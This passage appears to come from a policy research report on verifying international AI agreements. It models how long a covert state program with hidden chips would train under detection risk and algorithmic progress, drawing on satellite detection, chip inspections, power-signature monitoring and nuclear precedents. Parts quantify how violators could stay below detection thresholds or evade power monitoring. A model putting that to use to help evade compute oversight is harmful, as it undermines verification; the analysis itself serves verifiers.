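Nobody has estimated how fast algorithms would improve under an agreement that restricted research. Assuming a rate of 1.5x a year, a little over a third of the present growth rate, is reasonable if research slows without stopping. At that rate, the limit becomes 2.5 years. The table gives the best run length in months for this and other rates.

| Algorithmic progress per year | No failures | Fail in use, δ = 0.09 | Fail in use, δ = 0.20 | Age regardless of use, δ = 0.09 | Age regardless of use, δ = 0.20 |
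|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 10.9 | 10.5 | 10.0 | 11.4 | 12.1 |
| 2x | 17.3 | 16.3 | 15.2 | 18.5 | 20.4 |
| 1.5x | 29.6 | 26.7 | 24.1 | 33.5 | 40.8 |
| 1.2x | 65.8 | 53.5 | 44.4 | 90.7 | Start at once |

At 3x a year, an inspector can ignore chip failures when estimating run length. At 1.5x, the estimated length ranges from two years to nearly three and a half, depending on how chips age in storage, and there are hardly any data on that. These estimates leave out the risk of detection, which gives the program another reason to finish sooner.

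A longer best run doesn't make the program more dangerous. Suppose the program has five years until its deadline and no chips fail. If training recipes become 3x more efficient each year, its best run gives each chip the effective compute of 81 years of work with today's recipe. At 1.5x a year, the best run lasts 2.7 times as long and performs 2.7 times as many operations, but its effective compute per chip is equivalent to only 6.9 years of work with today's recipe, about a twelfth as much. Restricting research would therefore greatly weaken the models a hidden stock of chips could produce, even though it would push the program further past any limit set in raw FLOP.

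## How likely is a secret program to be found in a given year?

Nobody appears to have published a defensible estimate of how likely a secret AI program is to be discovered in a given year. Existing evidence covers how large a hidden data centre must be for satellites to identify it, and how quickly inspectors could catch forbidden training at a site they already monitor. The history of secret nuclear plants also provides actual times to discovery, but only a few.

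Calculations about run length use a detection rate, λ (lambda), which works like the attrition rate for chips. If p is the probability of discovery within a year, then

λ = −ln(1 − p)

and the chance of remaining undiscovered after t years is e^(−λt). A yearly probability of 20% gives λ = 0.22, and a program facing that rate has a 51% chance of lasting three years.

### Acquiring, holding and running chips

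A secret program can give itself away when it obtains its chips, while it keeps them, and while it trains on them. Let q be the chance that someone discovers the program during acquisition, λ_h the detection rate from holding chips for H years, and λ_r the extra rate from running them for L years. The program then stays secret with probability

(1 − q) · e^(−λ_h·H) · e^(−λ_r·L)

Suppose q is 30%, λ_h is 0.05, λ_r is 0.15 and the program must keep its chips for five years. It has a 47% chance of staying secret with a one-year run and a 35% chance with a three-year run. The second figure is 74% of the first, and that ratio doesn't depend on q or λ_h. When the holding period is fixed, only the risk that grows with running time affects the choice between the two runs. If the program can disband as soon as training ends, a longer run also means a longer holding period, so the relevant rate is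 λ_h + λ_r.

The risk of detection through acquisition depends more on the number of purchases than on time. A program that makes ten separate purchases, each with a 10% chance of attracting notice, has a 65% chance of being noticed at least once.

Chip smuggling in breach of US export controls gives some idea of how often such purchases are discovered. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting document nearly 300,000 of them, which is about 45% of the median estimate but less than a fifth of the highest. Neither share is the probability of catching a given buyer, because a few large cases can account for most of the documented chips. Evidence that a shipment went missing also doesn't show where the chips are now.

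The main risks of holding chips are that sales records could lead investigators to the owner, even years later, and that someone who knows about the chips could talk. If 100 people know and each has a 0.2% chance of exposing the program in any year, λ is about 0.2. Most of these people would know about the chips even if the chips weren't running, so the risk from them counts as a risk of holding chips. Running the chips adds risk because it takes extra staff, uses electricity and gives off heat.

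### How size affects detection

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing an agreement into three tasks: watching declared chips, controlling new ones and finding hidden ones. They compared eight proposals and found that most of the attention goes to declared chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations require less computing power.

Their main evidence on detection by satellite is a classifier by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres in images. It found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s and their supporting equipment need. It missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts.

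The difference comes largely from cooling. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. As facilities get smaller than this 10,000-H100 scale, their cooling equipment looks more ordinary and there are more places to check.

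| Facility size (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | Data centres worldwide at or above that power | Visibility from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Cooling plant is unusual for the size of the building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Between the figures above and below | Hard to tell from other commercial buildings |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | No distinctive feature |

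These counts leave out other buildings that use similar amounts of power. Among data centres alone, a test that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary sites would produce 100 to 300 false alarms at the smallest size. Inspectors would have to follow up each one, so the time to discovery depends on how many sites they can visit and whether the host state lets them in.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. They do not rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000, although they think one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

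Public researchers have located only a small share of the world's chips so far. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has identified facilities housing 15% of 20.2 million AI chips, in a project that looked only for large sites. It has traced 78% to an owning company. Governments with access to sales records and the right to inspect could do much better. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that they could locate 98.5%. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, say about 99% of chips are in large data centres that states could declare.

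None of these percentages is a yearly rate. A satellite survey can find a large facility in its first pass but might never find a small one, however often it is repeated. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if an agreement also stops new chips from reaching hidden sites, verifiers need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins. A program that escaped this first search would probably have a lower chance of being found each year afterwards, unless the verifiers improved their methods or someone revealed it.

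### What the authors of Plan A expect

The AI Futures Project's scenario, published in July 2026, includes a secret project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, well above the sizes that Koopmanschap and Barten consider hard to find. In replies to readers, the group writes that by 2040 it would be very confident that no such project existed. This confidence depends partly on technology that is not yet ready, such as dependable lie detectors and ways to audit AI systems without exposing private data. Without that technology, the group is less sure but still thinks a project this large would very likely be discovered.

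They don't say what probability they mean by "very likely". If it means 90% over the eleven years from 2029 to 2040, a constant λ would be 0.21, which gives a 19% chance of discovery each year. The yearly chance would be 14% if it means 80%, and 24% if it means 95%. All three are well short of near-certain discovery in any one year. At 19%, a program would still have an 81% chance of completing a one-year run.

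In its notes on further work for *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project says that many members of its team had different intuitions about covert projects. It thinks further work could significantly improve the analysis.

"Found" can mean that a government suspects a program or that it has unambiguous evidence of one, but what the program could train depends on when somebody stops it. A commenter on those notes quotes the project's supplement on covert projects, which estimates how much computing power China could divert before a deal "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". One of the plan's authors replies that the estimate does not yet account for later detection. Suspicion may come long before unambiguous evidence, and a government may need more time to act. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and don't model the response.

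### Why declared data centres are different

Verifiers have much better prospects at sites they know about, because they can choose how often to look. Under Shavit's proposal, each declared chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model in its memory. Inspectors would ask the owner to account for the records on the chips they sample. For a fixed number of chips in a forbidden run, the detection rate is approximately

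λ = chips inspected per year × share of the owner's chips in the run × chance that an inspected chip holds a record

Take an owner with 100,000 declared chips who uses 82 of them for a year to train a model the size of PaLM. Shavit calculates that inspectors would have to check 2,980 chips a year to catch the run with 90% probability. With a 95% chance that a chip used for a month holds a record, the formula gives

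λ = 2,980 × 0.00082 × 0.95 = 2.3

On the same 82 chips, inspectors would have a 68% chance of catching a six-month run and a 99% chance of catching a two-year run. A longer run is easier to catch because each extra month brings another round of inspections. But if the run takes longer because the same training is done on fewer chips, the chance of detection stays almost the same.

Inspecting enough chips to detect large training runs seems manageable. Shavit estimates that monitoring ten million chips worldwide for runs of 10^25 FLOP would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, this would require 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 employed by the UN's nuclear inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency, in 2021. These inspections depend on chips that keep reliable records, and many chips already sold lack the necessary security features.

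Inspections also help to protect the declared stock. Inspectors would check serial numbers against the register to confirm that the owner still has the chips. If an owner had moved 1% of its declared chips elsewhere, checking 500 at random would have a more than 99% chance of revealing a missing one. This check can't find chips that were never declared, because they wouldn't be on the register.

Monitoring electricity could reveal a secret program faster still. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes a meter outside the operator's control that measures the power entering a data centre. In large training runs, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and their power use rises and falls with this cycle. The method looks for this cycle even when its speed drifts.

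In simulations where the operator did not try to disguise the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Kimpson and colleagues also tested strategies for hiding the training. The most effective strategy evaded up to 73% of the five-minute checks, but continuous monitoring still caught 87% of these runs within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In a small training experiment, this strategy required 93% more computation to reach the same result.

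The results also show that assuming a constant λ can overstate the chance of detection over longer periods. For that hardest case, the method flagged 44% of runs within an hour and 75% within six hours. If every run had faced the same constant rate, it would have flagged 97% within six hours. The method caught the easier runs early, so the remaining runs were increasingly the ones that were harder to detect. For 25 of the 200 simulated runs, evidence did not accumulate on average, so longer observation with the same test would not be expected to expose them.

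The same thing could happen over years with hidden facilities. Suppose half of secret programs have λ = 1 and the other half have λ = 0.05. Verifiers would find 34% of the programs in the first year. In the fourth year they would find only 8% of those still hidden, because they would already have found nearly all the easy ones. The first-year rate would therefore greatly exaggerate the risk to a program that had already stayed hidden for three years.

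Kimpson and colleagues had no power measurements from a real large data centre. Some ordinary workloads have a similar rhythm and would also set off the detector. The method can't be used at a site whose location nobody knows. It gives a state a strong reason not to train in a declared facility, but it doesn't provide a detection rate for an undeclared one.

### Times to discovery of secret nuclear plants

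Secret nuclear facilities are the closest precedent with known dates. The table uses approximate dates from public accounts by the IAEA and the US government.

| Facility | Construction began | Found or revealed | Time undiscovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | 2001 | August 2002 | 1.5 years |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | 2006 | September 2009 | 3 years |
| Reactor near Deir ez-Zor, Syria | 2001 | 2007 | 6 years |

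If all three faced the same constant rate, the simplest estimate of λ is the number of discoveries divided by the total years undiscovered:

λ = 3 / (1.5 + 3 + 6) = 0.29

That corresponds to a 25% chance of discovery per year. With only three cases, the 95% interval is wide, from about 6% to 50% a year. The dates are also debatable. Iran said it began Fordow in 2007, but satellite images showed work at the site from 2002. Depending on the date used, λ lies between 0.21 and 0.32.

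The larger problem is that the list contains only plants that somebody found. If the true λ were 0.1 and researchers studied programs ten years after they began, about 37% would still be secret and missing from the data. The rest would have stayed secret for 4.2 years on average, from which the researchers would calculate λ = 0.24. A true rate of 10% a year could therefore produce data much like those in the table.

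Iraq shows how much one omitted case can matter. It worked on enriching uranium from about 1982, while IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites. The scale of the effort became clear only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to accept far more intrusive inspections. If one treats this as nine years without discovery by ordinary means, the estimate becomes

λ = 3 / (10.5 + 9) = 0.15

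or 14% a year. Any program that has never come to light would reduce it further, and nobody can know how many to add.

The public record also creates an error in the other direction, making λ too low if the aim is to estimate when another state first learns of a program. Governments may watch a site for some time before they announce it, so disclosure can come later than discovery. US officials said in 2009 that they had known about Fordow for several years.

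The comparison with AI has further limits. None of the three plants was operating when it was found, so their histories show the risk of discovery while a site is being built and equipped, but not the extra risk from running it, which is what matters for run length. A nuclear plant also needs specialised equipment and handles materials that can leave detectable traces. A few hundred AI chips can fit in an ordinary building, but a program with hundreds of thousands would need a power supply that is hard to overlook. Satellite coverage and image analysis have also improved since the 2000s.

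### Rates to use in calculations

Because there is no measured rate of discovery, a calculation has to use an assumed rate and show how the result changes with it. A range of 5% to 50% a year is reasonable because it matches the statistical interval from the three nuclear plants, though selection bias could mean the true figure is below that range. The lower end seems to suit a program with a few thousand chips or fewer better, since physical searches might miss it. The upper end suits a very large program under an agreement with broad rights of inspection.

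| Yearly chance of discovery | λ | Still secret after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 20% | 0.22 | 80% | 51% | 33% |
| 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 13% | 3% |

These rates combine the risk of being found while holding chips with the risk from running the training, because none of the evidence separates the two for an undeclared site. If most of the risk came from sales records or from people who knew about the chips before training began, using the full rate for λ_r would exaggerate the pressure to finish quickly.

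## How much does the risk of detection shorten a secret run?

When algorithms improve 3x a year, the risk of detection shortens a secret run by a few months at most, unless discovery is very likely. A program with a 30% yearly chance of discovery during training should train for 8.2 months instead of 10.9. If an agreement has stopped algorithmic progress, the risk of detection becomes the main reason to end the run, and the same 30% chance limits it to 2.8 years. Both figures assume that only training exposes the program and that the state loses everything if the program is discovered. Different assumptions can change them considerably.

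### Adding detection to the formula

Sevilla and colleagues' model has no term for the risk of being found, so the formulas below are new extensions of it. Take a program with a fixed stock of chips and a deadline T. It runs a risk only while it trains, at the rate λ, and if anyone finds it before the deadline it ends up with nothing. The effective compute it can expect from each chip is

E(S) = e^(g_S·S) · L · e^(−λ·L), with L = T − S

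The first two factors are the recipe's quality and the training time, as before, and the third is the chance that nobody finds the program during the run. Waiting now has two benefits, because each month of delay improves the recipe and also removes a month of exposure. Setting the derivative to zero gives

L = 1/(g_S + λ)

Detection therefore affects the best length exactly as faster algorithmic progress would. If chips also fail in use at the attrition rate δ, the same steps lead to

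L = (1/δ) · ln(1 + δ/(g_S + λ))

The table assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year. Its last two columns leave out chip failures.

| Yearly chance of discovery while training | Best run (months) | Best run with δ = 0.09 (months) | Chance of finishing undiscovered | Expected effective compute, relative to no risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 10.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 10.0 | 9.6 | 92% | 91% |
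| 20% | 9.1 | 8.8 | 84% | 83% |
| 30% | 8.2 | 8.0 | 78% | 75% |
| 50% | 6.7 | 6.5 | 68% | 61% |
| 80% | 4.4 | 4.4 | 55% | 41% |

The risk of detection lowers expected compute mainly because inspectors stop some programs, and much less because the others choose shorter runs. A program that chooses an 8.2-month run and escapes detection still has 96% of the effective compute it could have had with no risk. If the yearly chance of detection is 50%, a program that escapes has 90%. An inspector estimating how capable a successful secret model could be can therefore almost ignore the risk of detection, as long as algorithms keep improving at this pace.

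The program also loses little by ignoring the risk of discovery, unless the risk is very high. If it trained for 10.9 months anyway, it could still expect 96% of the best attainable result at a 30% yearly chance of discovery, 87% at 50%, and 57% at 80%. An inspector who assumes that a violator has calculated its run length correctly could therefore easily be wrong by several months.

### Risk that does not depend on training

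If the chips expose the program as much when they sit idle as when they are training, the program has to stay hidden until the deadline whatever start date it chooses, so the best run goes back to 10.9 months. Even so, with a 30% yearly chance of discovery and three years to go, only 34% of such programs would reach the deadline undiscovered.

If training adds to the risk of detection that comes from holding chips, only the added risk belongs in the formula. Its share of the total is unknown, so if the total risk is 30% a year, the best run could last anywhere from 8.2 to 10.9 months.

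The result changes again if the state has no deadline and can use its model as soon as training ends. With the same risk from the first day, idle or not, expected effective compute is

E = e^(g_S·S) · L · e^(−λ·(S + L))

The best length is now 1/λ, whatever the start date. The program should start at once if λ exceeds g_S, because the risk then grows faster than the recipe improves, and should wait if g_S is larger. If the recipe improves 3x a year, λ exceeds g_S only when the yearly chance of discovery is above 67%. At 80%, the program would start immediately and train for 7.5 months, longer than the 4.4 months in the table, because it can no longer avoid risk by delaying.

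If λ is smaller than g_S, waiting another month always raises expected compute, so under the model the program should never start. That makes no sense as a plan. Something else has to end the wait, such as a deadline or an expected slowdown in algorithmic progress.

Forest owners face a similar problem, because a fire can destroy a stand of trees before they sell the timber. In *Evaluating the effects of risk on the economics of juvenile spacing*, Reed and Apaloo show that when the fire hazard doesn't depend on thinning the trees, it acts like a higher discount rate, which makes the owner less patient. They also model the temporary extra hazard that thinning is believed to cause. For a secret program without a deadline, the risk of detection from holding chips corresponds to the hazard that doesn't depend on thinning, and the risk from training corresponds to the extra hazard from thinning.

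An agreement to pause AI development may itself set a deadline for a secret run. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies how long two rivals can sustain such a pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan summarises Plan A as an agreement reached in 2029, a pause at the level of top human experts in 2035, and a restart in 2040. A violator would want to finish before the restart, because a secret model loses much of its value once licensed developers can build better ones openly.

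### When research stops

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such limits. Some would monitor high-risk organisations or the use of declared chips, and others would look for covert projects.

With g_S at zero, the program should start at once. If it can use the model as soon as it stops, its best run is

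L = 1/λ

or the time until the deadline, if that is shorter. At a 30% yearly chance of discovery, this gives 2.8 years. Chip failures at δ = 0.09 reduce it to 2.5 years, and at δ = 0.20 to 2.2. Attrition has a larger effect here than at 3x a year because the run is long enough for many chips to fail.

A textbook problem in *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* has the same structure. A burglar gains an average of μ from each burglary, escapes each time with probability β, and loses everything if caught. The burglar should retire once the accumulated gains reach βμ/(1 − β). If each burglary stands for a month of training and the yearly chance of discovery is 30%, β is 0.971 and the program should stop after about 33 months. The continuous formula gives 33.6 months.

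Under the burglar's rule, when a secret program should stop depends on what it has gained so far, not on how long it has run. A program that unexpectedly lost six months to broken equipment should finish six months later than planned, because it can't undo the risk it has already taken and has less to lose by continuing than if it had stayed on schedule.

The next table gives the best run in months when research slows or stops. It leaves out chip failures.

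| Algorithmic progress per year | No risk | 10% yearly chance of discovery | 30% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 10.9 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| 2x | 17.3 | 15.0 | 11.4 | 8.7 | 5.2 |
| 1.5x | 29.6 | 23.5 | 15.7 | 10.9 | 6.0 |
| 1.2x | 65.8 | 41.7 | 22.3 | 13.7 | 6.7 |
| None | No limit | 114 | 33.6 | 17.3 | 7.5 |

The risk of detection matters more when research progress is slower. If research improves 1.5x a year, a 30% chance of discovery cuts the length of the best run almost in half. At an 80% chance, the rate of progress hardly matters, and the best run lasts four to eight months in every row of the table.

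The figures in the bottom row depend heavily on the assumption that the detection rate is constant. In the earlier mixed group, half of all secret programs face a detection rate of 1 a year and half face 0.05; suppose that those running a program can't tell which rate it faces. With research frozen, the best run for this group is about 20 years, because a program that has lasted several years is almost certainly one of those that are hard to find. A constant rate that gives the same share of discoveries in the first year, 34%, implies a best run of only 2.4 years. With research progress of 3x a year, the difference is much smaller: the best run is 8.1 months for the mixed group and 7.9 months for the constant rate. So under a research freeze, an inspector can't infer a maximum run length from the discovery rate in the first year or two.

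A state program might also still have some progress to wait for during a public freeze. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one person wants to stop researchers from sharing new methods and to place American and Chinese researchers in each other's laboratories. Another replies that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient method and could each use it in secret. If so, g_S could be close to zero for a private group and well above zero for a government. A third says that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If a small hidden program therefore got only a tenth of the usual growth rate, its best run would last about 26 months at a 30% yearly chance of discovery.

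### What discovery costs the state

So far the state has valued its model in proportion to effective compute. Capability grows more slowly than that. If value grows as a power θ of effective compute, the best length is

L = 1/(g_S + λ/θ)

Gan assumes that quadrupling the computation used for research only doubles the pace of progress, which corresponds to θ = 0.5. This describes research rather than the value of a finished model, but it is a reasonable illustration. At 3x a year and a 30% chance of discovery, the best run then drops from 8.2 to 6.6 months, because the extra computation from a longer run adds less value while discovery still destroys all of the run's value.

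On the capability scale built by Ho, Denain and colleagues, scores rise only with the logarithm of training compute. A state that valued its model this way would compare it with a model it could have without cheating, such as the best public one. If its run is on course for a value of V = ln(E/E₀), where E₀ is the effective compute of that alternative, the condition becomes 1/L = g_S + λ·V. A program on course for ten times the alternative's effective compute should run for 6.3 months, and one on course for a hundred times should run for only 4.4 months because it has more to lose by continuing.

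Discovery may not cost everything, however, because seizing the chips wouldn't necessarily remove every saved copy of the half-trained model. If a program kept the full value of the work done up to its discovery, discovery would merely end the run, just as the failure of all its chips would. The best length would be

L = (1/λ) · ln(1 + λ/g_S)

or 9.5 months at a 30% yearly chance. If it kept half the value, the best length would be 8.8 months. With research frozen, the difference is much larger. A program that keeps a share v of the value should run for 1/((1 − v)·λ), which is 5.6 years at v = 0.5. At v = 1 it has no reason to stop before the deadline.

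The state may also have something to fall back on that doesn't depend on its training. In Gan's example, a state that breaks a pause and gets away with it receives a payoff of 3.2. If its rival finds out in time, the rival restarts development, and both end up in an open race worth 1.0 to each. What the violator stands to lose is therefore 2.2, not 3.2. Let c be the payoff after discovery as a share of the payoff from success. Then

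1/L = g_S + λ · (1 − c)

Gan's numbers give c = 0.31 and a best run length of 8.9 months. A penalty makes c negative. If the harm from sanctions equals the value of a successful program, c is −1 and the best run length is 6.6 months.

| Assumption, at a 30% yearly chance of discovery | Best run at 3x a year | Best run with research frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Value proportional to effective compute, all lost on discovery | 8.2 months | 2.8 years |
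| Value grows with the square root of effective compute | 6.6 months | 1.4 years |
| Penalty as large as the value of success | 6.6 months | 1.4 years |
| Partly trained model keeps half its value | 8.8 months | 5.6 years |
| Partly trained model keeps all its value | 9.5 months | Until the deadline |
| Fallback worth 31% of success, as in Gan's example | 8.9 months | 4.1 years |

At 3x a year, the best run lasts between six and ten months under all these assumptions. With research frozen, it ranges from 1.4 years to no limit, so the 2.8-year figure is much less certain than the 8.2-month one.

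A delay between discovery and action also helps the program. If other states need six months to stop a program they have found, the program loses its run only if they find it more than six months before the run ends. At a 30% yearly chance of detection, this delay raises the program's expected compute by about 20% but leaves the best run length at 8.2 months. A delay longer than 8.2 months would also lengthen the best run, to at most 10.9 months, because the program could then finish before anyone could intervene.

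### When the state needs a minimum capability

A state may care less about the total than about reaching a particular level. In Gan's model, a secret advance succeeds when the state that was behind catches up with its paused rival. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) likewise calls for verifiers to detect a violation before a state gains "any meaningful unauthorized advantage".

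If a secret program risks detection only while training, and needs a fixed amount of effective compute by the deadline with no use for more, it should start as late as it can while still reaching that target. The detection rate then affects its chance of success but not the length of its run. With growth of 3x a year, a program that needs half of the maximum it could achieve would train for only 2.5 months. One that needs 90% would train for 6.6 months, and one that needs the maximum would train for 10.9 months.

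If the program has no deadline and faces the same risk whether its chips are idle or busy, it should simply finish as early as possible, and by Gottbrath and colleagues' rule its longest worthwhile run is 10.9 months. If training adds to the risk, the program should wait longer. Its best run is then

L = h/g_S

where h is the idle detection rate divided by the rate during training. If training doubles the risk, h is 0.5 and the longest worthwhile run is 5.5 months.

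Algorithmic progress shortens the time that verifiers have to catch a secret program. If algorithms improve 3x a year, a result that takes twelve months of training today will take four months a year from now on the same chips. With a 30% yearly chance of discovery, verifiers would catch 30% of the programs that start today but only 11% of those that start a year later. A research freeze would stop this decline in detection, a benefit that is easy to miss because the longest worthwhile runs are longer under a freeze.

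Gan finds a similar decline with a different cause. In Gan's model, both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret advance goes faster the later it begins. The trailing country would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating when the pause began, 8.6 months if it started a year later, and 5.7 months if it started two years later. The cheating country in this model can use its growing national computing power, whereas a program confined to a fixed hidden stock would benefit only from better algorithms.

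Gan's model also covers whether a state would cheat at all, which the run-length formula leaves out. In Gan's example, complying is worth 2.5, undetected cheating 3.2, and detected cheating 1.0. Complying is therefore better if the chance of being caught in time is above (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 32%. At the start of the pause, when catching up takes a year, a 32% yearly chance of discovery is enough. After two years, the yearly chance has to be 55%. Monitoring also costs money, and in the example neither country would pay for more than about a 49% yearly chance of discovery, so the agreement stops being sustainable after 18.9 months. If either country needed a month to restart development after cheating was discovered, the agreement would stop being sustainable after 14.8 months.

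These payoffs are illustrative, and Gan says no evidence guides the values behind them. They still show why a calculated best run shouldn't be read as a prediction. At a 50% yearly chance of discovery, the 6.7-month run in the first table has a 32% risk of discovery, which would leave a state with Gan's payoffs indifferent between cheating and complying. With research frozen, a run of length 1/λ has a 63% risk of discovery at any detection rate, so such a state would not attempt it. At a 30% yearly chance of discovery, it would cheat only if it could succeed within about 13 months.

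### More chips or more time

A program that needs a fixed total of F operations can reach it with many chips in a short time or with fewer chips over a longer one. More chips may also make it easier to find. Let the detection rate for N chips be

λ(N) = a + b · N^k

The constant a covers risks that don't depend on size, such as a leak by someone who knows about the program. The second term grows with the number of chips, and k says how steeply. Because the run takes a time proportional to F/N, total exposure, meaning the detection rate multiplied by the time, is proportional to

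λ(N)/N = a/N + b · N^(k − 1)

If k is at most 1, more chips always help (assuming that a is above zero). Doubling the number halves the time and less than doubles the detection rate. If k is greater than 1, exposure is lowest when

N^k = a/(b · (k − 1))

At k = 2, for example, the best number is the one at which size accounts for half of the detection rate.

The risk of detection rises slowly as a program moves away from the best number of chips. Suppose k is 2 and, with the best number of chips, a and b·N² are both 0.05 and the run takes two years. The program then has an 82% chance of finishing undiscovered. That chance falls to 78% with half or twice as many chips, and to 65% with a quarter or four times as many. An inspector who knew a, b and k precisely would therefore still have to consider programs of very different sizes.

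Shavit's scheme for declared chips is roughly the special case where a is zero and k is 1, so exposure doesn't depend on N.

A program with a fixed stock of chips can't raise N above that stock, and it should use all of them if k is at most 1. If a state still has to obtain the chips, each purchase adds a risk that depends on how many it buys and not on how long they run, so the best number can be finite even when k is below 1. Very short runs on very many chips would also lose time exchanging data between chips. If the target is effective compute, algorithmic progress favours using more chips, because a shorter run can start later and use better algorithms.

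Nobody has measured k for hidden facilities, and a single value probably doesn't fit all sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to become much harder below a certain size, which suggests that the detection rate rises steeply around that size and is fairly flat below it. Where the rate is flat, using more chips reduces total exposure because the run finishes sooner, so a violator would have reason to use about as many as it could without inspectors noticing. Improving detection at the largest sites would do little against such a program. If inspectors could halve the size at which they reliably recognise a facility, a program that stayed below it would need twice as long to do the same total computation, and would face about twice the exposure from leaks and other risks that don't depend on size.

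## How much training can a given number of hidden chips deliver?

A program with 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents could perform about 8 × 10^26 operations in eight months, more than the largest training run with a public estimate. If an agreement had frozen research and the program trained for two and a half years, it could reach about 2.8 × 10^27. Both totals rise in proportion to the number of chips, which is much harder to estimate than anything else in the calculation.

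### From chips to FLOP

An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation it sustains 4.0 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 1.25 × 10^22 operations a year. For N chips, an attrition rate δ and a run of L years,

total FLOP = N × 1.25 × 10^22 × (1 − e^(−δL))/δ

At the cautious failure rate of δ = 0.09, the average working time per chip (the last factor) is 0.65 years for an eight-month run and 2.24 years for a 2.5-year run. Failures therefore reduce the number of operations by 3% in the shorter run and 10% in the longer one.

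For a program with a 30% chance per year of being discovered while it trains, the best length for a training run is eight months if algorithms improve 3x a year and 2.5 years if research has stopped.

| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | FLOP in eight months | FLOP in 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 | 8.1 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^27 |
| 500,000 | 4.0 × 10^27 | 1.4 × 10^28 |

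The program has a 79% chance of finishing the shorter run undiscovered and a 41% chance of finishing the longer one. Given those odds, 100,000 chips would deliver an average of 6.4 × 10^26 operations with the shorter run and 1.1 × 10^27 with the longer one. The longer run yields 3.5 times as much if it succeeds, but only 1.8 times as much on average. Using the same 30% for every row is a simplification, since 500,000 chips are probably harder to hide than 10,000.

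### How fast the chips really run

Two published training runs suggest that 40% utilisation is slightly high. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B in 30.8 million H100-hours, using 35% of the chips' 16-bit peak. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million hours on H800s, which have the H100's computing speed but slower connections. Using Scher and colleagues' figure of 3 × 10^24 operations, its utilisation was about 30%. Both models date from 2024, and developers of newer ones seldom publish enough to repeat the calculation. At 35% utilisation, every total in the table would be an eighth lower.

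Scher and colleagues assume that chips run at 50% of their 8-bit peak, which they call "realistic but optimistic". This gives 2.5 times as many operations per chip as the 40% of the 16-bit peak used here. DeepSeek did much of its training with 8-bit numbers and still reached only about 30% of the 16-bit peak, so the full benefit of the faster format is hard to obtain.

Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* gives an even higher conversion, with 27 million H100-equivalents performing about 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. Each chip would have to sustain 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which an H100 can reach only with 8-bit numbers, at about 65% of its 8-bit peak. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, the same chips would perform 9 × 10^28 operations, less than a third as many.

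The unit used to count chips has two definitions. Scher and colleagues compare chips by their 16-bit speed, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses 8-bit speed. The two counts agree for any chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, as the H100 does, but they can differ for other chips.

Counting in H100-equivalents also treats old and new chips as interchangeable, although older chips usually have less memory and slower connections. This probably matters little for a stock that is a few years old. IFP, a US think tank, notes that past generations were used to train frontier models for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100.

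The estimate must be reduced further if the chips are divided among many sites, because training over slower connections is less efficient. The size of this reduction is uncertain. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) estimates from simulations that one additional registration rule would nearly double the cost of distributed training, so the reduction could easily reach a factor of two.

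### Smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden

Smuggling into China is the best-studied case of AI chips moving outside official channels. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in through 2025. The estimate combines two calculations. One, based on chips that allegedly left legal supply chains, gives a median of 530,000. The other, based on the number of sellers in China and their sales volumes, gives 700,000.

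Both calculations depend on guesses about unobserved quantities. For the first, Epoch AI assumes that public cases cover about a quarter of all diverted chips, with a range of 10% to 80%. It chose the one-quarter figure partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second borrows much of its method from an earlier estimate by CNAS, a Washington think tank. As part of that work, CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found listings that implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but it warned that the data were probably unreliable.

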